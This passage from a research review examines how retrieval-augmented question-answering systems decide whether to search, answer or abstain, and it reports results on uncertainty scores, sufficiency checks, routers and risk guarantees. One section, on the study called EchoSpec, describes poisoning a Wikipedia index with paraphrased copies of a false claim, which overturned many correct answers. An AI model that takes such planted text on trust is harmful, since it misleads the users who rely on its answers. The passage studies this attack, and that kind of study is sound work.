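GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the general-knowledge ones. Both got 83% of the news questions right. Under the scoring used earlier, GPT-5 mini would average about 0.70 points per news question and Mistral Small about 0.29.

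Mistral answered 38 of the 39 questions it searched for correctly, but it chose which questions to search for, so it would probably have been right less often if it had searched on the rest. GPT-5 mini, which used a different search tool, was right on 84% of the news questions it searched for. Searching would still probably have helped Mistral correctly answer many of the 90 questions it declined.

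The models searched more often on news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent". About 58% of the news questions had such a cue, compared with one of the 200 general-knowledge questions. Mistral searched on 34% of the news questions with a cue and 2% of those without. The rates were 98% and 82% for GPT-5 mini, and 99% and 77% for Grok. The models may therefore have been responding partly to these cues instead of judging what they knew. The comparison can't settle this, because the questions with and without cues may differ in other ways.

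The study also has measurement faults. Mistral was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, but GPT-5 mini didn't receive this instruction because of a coding error. A second call converted Mistral's written answer into a choice of option without access to the question or the options, so some of the 90 abstentions may be conversion errors. The same procedure recorded correct answers for about 99% of the general-knowledge questions, which suggests that it usually worked when the answer was clear.

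The benchmark has other, more general faults. The code marked every Gemini 2.5 Flash reply as a search, so that model's decisions are unknown. Some news questions refer to an unnamed article, and some of the recorded answers are wrong. The results are good evidence that one version of Mistral Small, as configured here, rarely searched when it should have, but weak evidence about language models in general.

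An agent can also give up too early after searching. *SciExplore* (2026) describes a research agent looking for mutations in the RNLS gene linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. When the first page of results had no direct match, the agent concluded that no such evidence existed and stopped. It could have tried synonyms or looked up the condition in a catalogue of genetic studies. In the numerical example above, there is still a 29% chance that the source contains the answer after one failed search.

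### Taking retrieved text as proof that an answer exists

Without a search tool, Kimi K2 correctly told Xie and colleagues that Atlantis has no accepted coordinates. After one search, it found a theory about where Atlantis was and presented it as an answer, giving the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising location.

Confidence scores can be wrong in a similar way. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) measured the uncertainty of two older 7-billion-parameter models before and after giving them documents. The table shows two of the measures on PopQA. Predictive entropy is high when the model gives low probabilities to its own sampled answers. The other measure roughly counts the different meanings among ten sampled answers, so a value of 1 means they all agree.

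| Model and measure | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, different meanings | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, different meanings | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Adding a document lowered the average uncertainty even when the document was irrelevant. In both cases, Mistral went from about four different answers to about one. But agreement among samples doesn't always indicate confidence in an answer, because the samples would also agree if all ten replies said that the document didn't help.

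When Llama 2 gave the same answer before and after an irrelevant document, its predictive entropy rose from 0.90 to 0.91 on PopQA and from 0.87 to 1.16 on TriviaQA. The fall in average entropy on PopQA must therefore come from questions on which the document changed the answer.

The model's uncertainty usually fell when it was given a document that contradicted its answer, though it should have risen. With documents from a keyword search, the number of different meanings among Llama 2's answers fell from 2.45 to 1.34 when the model kept a wrong answer, and from 2.59 to 1.45 when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

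This test is indirect because the researchers assumed that a document contradicted the model's answer if the answer was wrong. Some documents may have supported the wrong answer or not mentioned it. With documents hand-picked for relevance, uncertainty still fell when Llama 2 kept a wrong answer, but the drop was not statistically significant. A second version of the test, which used a classifier to compare the document with the answer, gave results similar to the first.

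A system that stops searching when confidence passes a threshold could stop because it has found some text, even if that text doesn't answer the question. Soudani and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the uncertainty according to how well the document supported the answer. On NQ-Open, this raised the AUROC of one measure from 0.675 to 0.759.

### When the index has no answer

Search tools contribute to this confusion because they usually return their best matches even when none is relevant. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions and removed the passages containing the answers from an index of Wikipedia, so the questions still had answers but a search could not find them. With an ordinary search tool, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

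The researchers tried two remedies. One was a general instruction to reply "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence. The other replaced the passages with a message that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over the two datasets.

| Model | Ordinary tool (%) | With the instruction (%) | With the "no reliable results" message (%) |
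|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 19 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 42 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 36 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 21 | 4 |

The message worked very well for the Qwen models, which suggests that the irrelevant passages had encouraged them to answer. Keeping the passages and putting a low-confidence warning above them had little effect on the two models tested. The researchers knew when to show the message because they had removed the answers themselves. In practice, a system would have to detect failed searches, which is harder. When a simple predictor did this from the search tool's scores, Qwen3-8B abstained on only about 26% of the questions.

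Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the message. About 39% of their replies were correct without any supporting passage, and abstaining every time would lose those correct answers. After a failed search, a model should therefore answer if p0, the probability that its closed-book answer is right, is high enough.

Repetition can be misleading too. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia index that still contained the correct source. Eight copies overturned 58–73% of the models' previously correct answers. The copies filled the top results, and the models stopped searching sooner. For three versions of one Qwen model, the share of runs that found the correct source fell from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

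When these models did find the correct source, they switched to the false claim about as often with eight copies as with one. This suggests that the copies misled the models mainly by keeping them from finding the source. A confidence estimate based only on what the model had read would not reveal the problem, because several of the passages would agree.

### Other explanations for the same failures

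We would expect these failures from a system that confuses the three quantities, but they don't prove that the models rely on one internal score. The training reward could also cause them. Many search agents are trained with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way, its abstention rate on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. But this training doesn't fully explain the failures, because every model they tested, including those trained without it, abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

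Prompts also affect abstention. In the study by Xie and colleagues, telling six models that a question might be unanswerable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% but lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points. That gain in abstention is larger than the average loss caused by adding search. GPT-4o-mini also abstained less after a run of answerable questions than after a run of unanswerable ones, even though the final question was the same, so it was probably following the pattern of the conversation.

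Models can also fail to act on a correct judgement of the evidence, just as some fail to act on their own confidence. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that could fail and return unrelated paragraphs. When asked on a separate copy of the conversation, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when forced to answer at that point.

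The original prompt didn't include the limit of eight actions or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search may have seemed harmless. When the researchers added both, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on their last action, regardless of what the searches had returned. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop without being prompted depended partly on the evidence. It still used all eight actions on 45% of the questions where it had rated five results in a row useless.

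There is also some evidence that models can identify why a question has no answer. When the models in *HopRefusalBench* explicitly refused, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time. They may have noticed the flaw less often in questions they didn't refuse. In 16% to 42% of the runs where a retrieved document had exposed the flaw, the model searched again and then answered as if the question were sound. The test can't show whether the model overlooked the flaw or recognised it and answered anyway.

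## Do systems with separate estimators do better?

A system with several estimators usually also has more training data, an extra model or an extra search, and any of these could explain a better result. The fairest evidence comes from experiments that change only what the system estimates, but few papers include such an experiment.

### Deciding before the search

In *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early system with four small classifiers that read a Llama 2 model's hidden activations. The system applies them in a fixed order. If the user asks for a search, it searches. Otherwise, it answers from memory if the request needs no facts (a rap about staying positive, for example), and searches if the answer changes over time. For the remaining questions, it searches only if the model seems unable to answer from memory. That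 last classifier estimates something close to p0, while the other three recognise kinds of request. The system never abstains, and it doesn't check whether a question has an answer.

The researchers also built a benchmark of when to search, on which the version with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 85.3% of the time. The best of three earlier methods managed 62.1%. But the benchmark has one part for each classifier, and each earlier method used a single criterion, so those methods were bound to do badly on most of it. The advantage was much smaller on six ordinary datasets:

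| Policy | Average score, 7B model | Average score, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 43.1 | 44.4 |
| Always search | 49.2 | 52.1 |
| Four classifiers | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Never or always search, whichever is better for each dataset | 52.2 | 54.1 |

The last row, calculated from the published scores for each dataset, uses hindsight, but it shows that a system could beat the four classifiers just by recognising which dataset a question came from. Most of the gain over always searching therefore probably comes from recognising kinds of request. On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, where the main issue is whether the model knows the answer, the 7B system beat the better fixed policy by only 0.3 and 0.7 points. It searched on 50% and 25% of the questions, so estimating the model's knowledge avoided many searches but barely improved the answers.

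Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, propose separating two reasons a model may be unsure. Under their proposal, the model should search when it has seen too little about a fact, as may be the case for the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small football club. It should reason for longer about which answer is current when it has seen several, as it probably has for the head coach of Chelsea. Two hidden-state classifiers would estimate how often a fact appears in the training data and how evenly the data is divided between competing versions of it.

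The Chelsea example shows a difficulty with this division, because more reasoning can identify the latest coach in the training data but not one appointed afterwards. The older system's classifier for changing facts would send this question to the search tool, which seems safer.

Dey and colleagues have not yet tested their two estimators. Their preliminary results use one existing uncertainty score at a time to decide when Llama 2 should search on Natural Questions. With semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, the system did 5.9% better than when it never searched and 3.3% better than when it always searched. These results support using a single score to decide when to search.

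*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) provides more direct evidence for treating ambiguity separately. It reports that ordinary uncertainty measures, even combined, don't distinguish ambiguous questions from missing knowledge, and that adding an ambiguity classifier helps predict errors. It doesn't test whether the classifier leads to better choices between searching, asking for clarification and abstaining.

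### Judging the passages after a search

After searching, a system can also check whether the results contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

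The definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true, so a rater can apply it without knowing the correct answer. But a page with a false claim may count as sufficient. Insufficient text also doesn't mean the question is unanswerable, because the search may have missed the right page.

Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether the text was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the models answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Some of the questions were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and others needed one more fact that the model already knew.

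Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression, and had the model answer only when the score passed a threshold. They compared this method with a threshold on confidence alone, with both methods answering the same share of questions. On HotpotQA, accuracy on answered questions was more than 10% higher than with confidence alone for Gemma 27B when it answered only the questions rated safest, and more than 5% higher for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression weight on sufficiency was zero, so there was no gain.

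The comparison adds a second model as well as a new quantity, because the sufficiency labels came from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that processed the passages independently. FLAMe's estimate of whether the answer was right might have helped as much as its sufficiency labels did. The regression also combines its two inputs into one number, which it uses only to choose between answering and abstaining.

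*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) checks a proposed answer against the retrieved passages and labels it supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. It scores each passage separately, then combines the scores with measures of disagreement between passages and the search tool's confidence. This is meant to catch cases where every passage looks relevant but a necessary fact is missing. The table shows its average F1 over the three labels on a benchmark made from HotpotQA.

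| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Averaging the passage scores | 0.652 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |
| SURE-RAG without the search tool's scores | 0.837 |
| SURE-RAG with scores from a keyword search | 0.835 |
| One model reading all the passages together | 0.889 |

With scores from an ordinary keyword search, SURE-RAG did clearly worse than the single model that reads everything together, which used no search scores. It appeared to match that model only when its search scores came from the way the researchers had constructed the benchmark. Removing the measure of disagreement slightly improved SURE-RAG, and removing either the measure of conflict or the measure of coverage changed its F1 by less than 0.001. The separate parts make its decisions easier to inspect, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy.

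When the system answered 30% of the questions, 16% of its answers lacked support, compared with 26% for averaging. When it answered 70%, it had no advantage over averaging. It also transferred poorly to HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, where its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.334 and GPT-4o's was 0.739.

Qiu and colleagues have the system abstain both when an answer is refuted and when it merely lacks support. The two labels could lead to different actions, such as correcting a refuted answer and searching again when support is lacking, but the experiments don't test this.

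### Four combinations of memory and retrieval

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, combine what the model knows with what the search found. They count a question as known if enough of the model's sampled closed-book answers are right, and use GPT-4o to judge whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. This gives four quadrants, shown here with the shares for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA:

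| | Passages contain the answer | Passages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Answer (20%) | Answer from memory (10%) |
| **Model doesn't know it** | Answer from the passages (39%) | "I don't know" (32%) |

The researchers trained the model on 10,000 pairs of better and worse replies, where the quadrant determined which reply was better. They then repeated the training using only one of the two judgements to decide when the model should say "I don't know". Because they kept the other training settings the same, this is one of the clearest available tests of whether separate estimators help.

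The paper's accuracy measure gives credit for abstaining only in the bottom-right quadrant, which could favour a model trained with the same quadrants. The last column avoids most of this problem by using the earlier scoring (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining), without deducting anything for searches. These scores and the percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

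| How the training decided when to abstain | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Abstentions (%) | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 46 | 54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Model doesn't know | 21 | 29 | 50 | −0.07 |
| Passages lack the answer | 32 | 19 | 48 | 0.13 |
| Both | 42 | 22 | 36 | 0.20 |

Using both judgements was better than using either alone. The model trained only on the judgement of its own knowledge learned to decline many questions it could have answered from the passages, much like a system that mistakes a low p0 for a low p1. Even with both judgements, about 38% of the abstentions were on questions whose answers the model knew or the passages contained.

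The separation matters here mainly in the training labels. When a user asks a question, the finished model writes an answer or "I don't know" without comparing two scores. Sun and colleagues added a part that predicts the quadrant during training, but removing it lowered accuracy only from 64.1% to 63.1%.

The experiment also leaves out two decisions considered in earlier sections. The model receives three passages for every question, so it never chooses whether to search. All the questions have answers, so those in the bottom-right quadrant are ones the model can't answer with what it has, though a better search might find the answer.

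### The case for merging the signals

Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. Their system, UniCR, collects token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, support from retrieved passages and the results of any automatic checks, such as running generated code. A small trained model turns these into one calibrated probability that the answer is right. The system answers if that probability passes a threshold and declines otherwise.

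This design is right for the final step because, if no more searches are possible and every abstention is worth the same, only the probability that the answer is right matters, as under Chow's rule. Sufficient passages and agreement among samples help because they are evidence about that probability. The regression in *Sufficient Context* uses the same approach on a smaller scale.

But the merged probability isn't enough to decide whether to search. A score of 0.4 could mean that the system hasn't yet looked up an easily found fact, or that it has read every relevant page and the sources conflict. Searching would help much more in the first case.

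When the probability is too low, UniCR uses another measure to decide whether to search again. It searches once more only if the passages support few of the answer's claims. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the system never estimates how much the extra search would help. Oehri and colleagues report that UniCR is better calibrated and makes fewer errors than simpler methods, but they describe their models and datasets too loosely for those figures to be strong evidence.

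### What a risk guarantee covers

A calibrated score still needs a threshold. Badshah and colleagues' grading system uses one threshold before a search and another after it, and they choose both to control the error rate among the verdicts the system accepts. They run the system on labelled examples, count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, and compute a 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate. A pair of thresholds is acceptable if this limit is below the user's target.

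A strict error target takes many examples to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 accepted verdicts, even if none of them is wrong, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

The proof applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. The chosen pair's low error count may therefore be partly luck. A stricter version corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 1,000 labelled examples, the procedure may try up to a million pairs, which raises the minimum number of error-free verdicts from 59 to 328. In the experiments, the average error rate stayed at or below the target even without the correction.

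The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones and that the models, task and quality of the search results stay the same. The researchers tested the assumption about search results by repeating the searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below their targets.

The guarantee doesn't show that a search was worthwhile or that a question had an answer. It also covers verdicts about another model's answers, so correctly marking a wrong answer as wrong counts as a success. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a similar gap. Its guarantee covers only whether relevant passages found by the search are included in the evidence the system considers, not the verdict the system draws from them.

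With an error target of 20%, adding the search and second threshold raised the share of verdicts that Qwen3-8B could accept on NQ-Open from 7% to 82%. Most of this gain probably comes from the search, which raised the accuracy of all verdicts from 54% to 79%. A system that searched every time would therefore be close to the target, and one threshold might be enough to reach it. The initial check is still useful for avoiding searches, since the larger Qwen3-14B could settle about 45% of TriviaQA cases without one.

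### A router with two scores

Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, tested a system with separate scores for memory and retrieval, and set four success criteria before running it. The memory score came from the probabilities of the closed-book answer's tokens. The retrieval score measured how closely the answer given after a search resembled the retrieved text. The system abstained if both scores were low or if they were high but nearly equal. Otherwise, it used the answer with the higher score.

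The system met two of the four criteria. The answers it gave were more accurate than those it withheld, and a penalty on the memory score improved its choices. But it failed to beat its own components or simple alternatives such as always searching. On scientific documents, 68.4% of its chosen answers were right, including those it withheld, compared with 80.6% for always searching. On encyclopedia articles, the figures were 74.6% and 81.4%. With abstention, the system answered 81% of the questions on scientific documents and got 72.5% of those right, still below the 80.6% achieved by always searching and answering every question.

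Each of the four models answered only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions correctly from memory but incorrectly with retrieval. Even perfect choices by the system would therefore have raised accuracy over always retrieving by less than half a percentage point, in line with the limit from *Know Before You Fetch*. The possible gain was this small because another model had written the questions from the passages that contained the answers, and answers from memory were right only 6% to 8% of the time.

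That limit kept the system from winning but does not explain why it lost by so much. One likely reason is that it converted both scores to percentile ranks. A typical memory answer and a typical retrieval answer then both rank near 0.5, although the retrieval answer is about ten times as likely to be right. The penalty on the memory score only partly corrected this. A system that compares two scores must have them on the same scale, whereas a gate with a tuned threshold can work without calibration.

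Lee and colleagues tested the router on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and did not train an estimator of either answer's correctness, so their result is weak evidence against separate estimators in general. It does show that developers should count the questions on which only one of the two answers is correct before building something to choose between them.

### One question through a three-part controller

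None of these systems estimates answerability, answer confidence and search benefit together. The earlier question about who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award can illustrate how a controller might combine them. The scoring is the same as before, including the 0.1-point deduction for each search.

The controller estimates a 90% chance that the question is answerable. If it is, a search should lead to the right answer 90% of the time, so p1 = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

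The model's confidence in its best guess, p0, is 0.10, so answering now is worth 2 × 0.10 − 1 = −0.8. The controller could answer immediately only if p0 were above 0.95, because even a perfect search would then gain less than the 0.1 deducted for searching.

The search benefit is 0.81 − 0.10 = 0.71. Each correction adds 2 points and searching deducts 0.1, so searching and then answering is worth 2 × 0.71 − 0.1 = 1.32 points more than answering now. Searching and then answering therefore has a value of 0.52, which is also higher than the value of abstaining. If the controller could always recognise a failed search and abstain, the value would be 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71.

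The controller therefore searches. If it finds a page naming Michio Sugeno, the system can then use a merged confidence score like UniCR's and answer if that score is above 0.5. If it finds no such page, the score should stay low, and the system abstains or evaluates whether to search again.

Using a fixed cut-off for answerability instead of treating it as a probability can change the decision. Suppose the system had wrongly estimated answerability at 0.4 instead of 0.9. A rule that rejects every question below 0.5 would abstain, but p1 would still be 0.36, and a search would be worth 0.26 if the system could recognise failures. For a question that the model can't answer from memory, the right cut-off would then be about 0.11, compared with about 0.61 if the system always answered after searching. A developer therefore needs to know how well the system judges its search results before choosing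 the cut-off.

The example also assumes a good estimate of p1, but in earlier experiments the benefit of searching was very hard to predict beforehand. If the developer has to set p1 to 0.81 for every question that passes the answerability check, the controller becomes a confidence gate applied after that check, searching when p0 is below 0.76 and answering otherwise.

### Errors in one estimator spread to the others

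Each additional estimator can make mistakes that the others can't correct, as with the four classifiers built by Cheng and colleagues. The table compares each classifier's accuracy on its own part of the benchmark with the whole system's accuracy on that part.

| What the classifier detects | Classifier alone (%) | Whole system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a search | 98.3 | 91.9 |
| The request needs facts | 99.7 | 90.4 |
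| The answer changes over time | 99.4 | 86.7 |
| The model knows the answer | 72.6 | 72.3 |

The last classifier, which is the weakest, probably causes most of the losses. Half of the questions in the third row have stable answers that the model should know, so they reach this classifier. If it wrongly sends a quarter of them to the search tool, the system's accuracy falls by 12.5 points, which is almost exactly the observed fall. The other classifiers are more accurate but don't correct these errors. Fine-tuning the entire 7B model for the last classifier's task raised accuracy on that task only to 75.7%.

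An answerability check can do more harm than good when unanswerable questions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have no answer, and a check rejects 80% of those but also 10% of the answerable ones. It then correctly rejects 40 questions and wrongly rejects 95. If the system would have averaged 0.6 points on those 95, the check loses 57 points. On the other 40, it saves from 4 points (if the system would have abstained on all of them after a wasted search) to 44 (if it would have answered all of them wrongly).

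With these error rates, if the system always answers after searching, the check helps once more than about 6% of questions are unanswerable. If the system always recognises failed searches, that threshold rises to about 43%. The check would help more if users placed extra value on an explanation of why no answer exists.

### The labels each estimator needs

Separate estimators also need different kinds of labelled data, which go out of date for different reasons.

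| Estimate | Labels needed | What can make them out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | Closed-book answers marked right or wrong | A new model |
| Search benefit | Marked answers with and without a search, preferably from several runs | A new model or a change to the search tool |
| Answerability | Judgements of whether each question has an answer | New facts |
| Sufficiency of passages | Judgements of whether the passages contain an answer | Mainly a different definition of sufficiency |
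| Missing or conflicting knowledge, as Dey and colleagues define them | Counts of each version of a fact in the training data | New training data |

(Any of the estimators may also need new labels if users start asking different kinds of questions.)

Some of these labels are easy to obtain. For the classifier that detects requests for a search, Cheng and colleagues generated 3,000 such requests from ten handwritten ones and inserted them into existing questions. To learn what the model knew, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. This standard is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of getting each answer right would meet it only 35% of the time. Counting facts in the training data is much harder, and usually impossible for anyone outside the company that trained the model.

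Labelling search benefit requires graded answers both with and without a search, but a developer may already have these. Badshah and colleagues ran their grader both ways on every labelled example to choose their thresholds, and used the results only to control errors among accepted verdicts. A developer could also use such results to identify which searches corrected a verdict and which made a correct one wrong, then train and test an estimator of search benefit on those labels.
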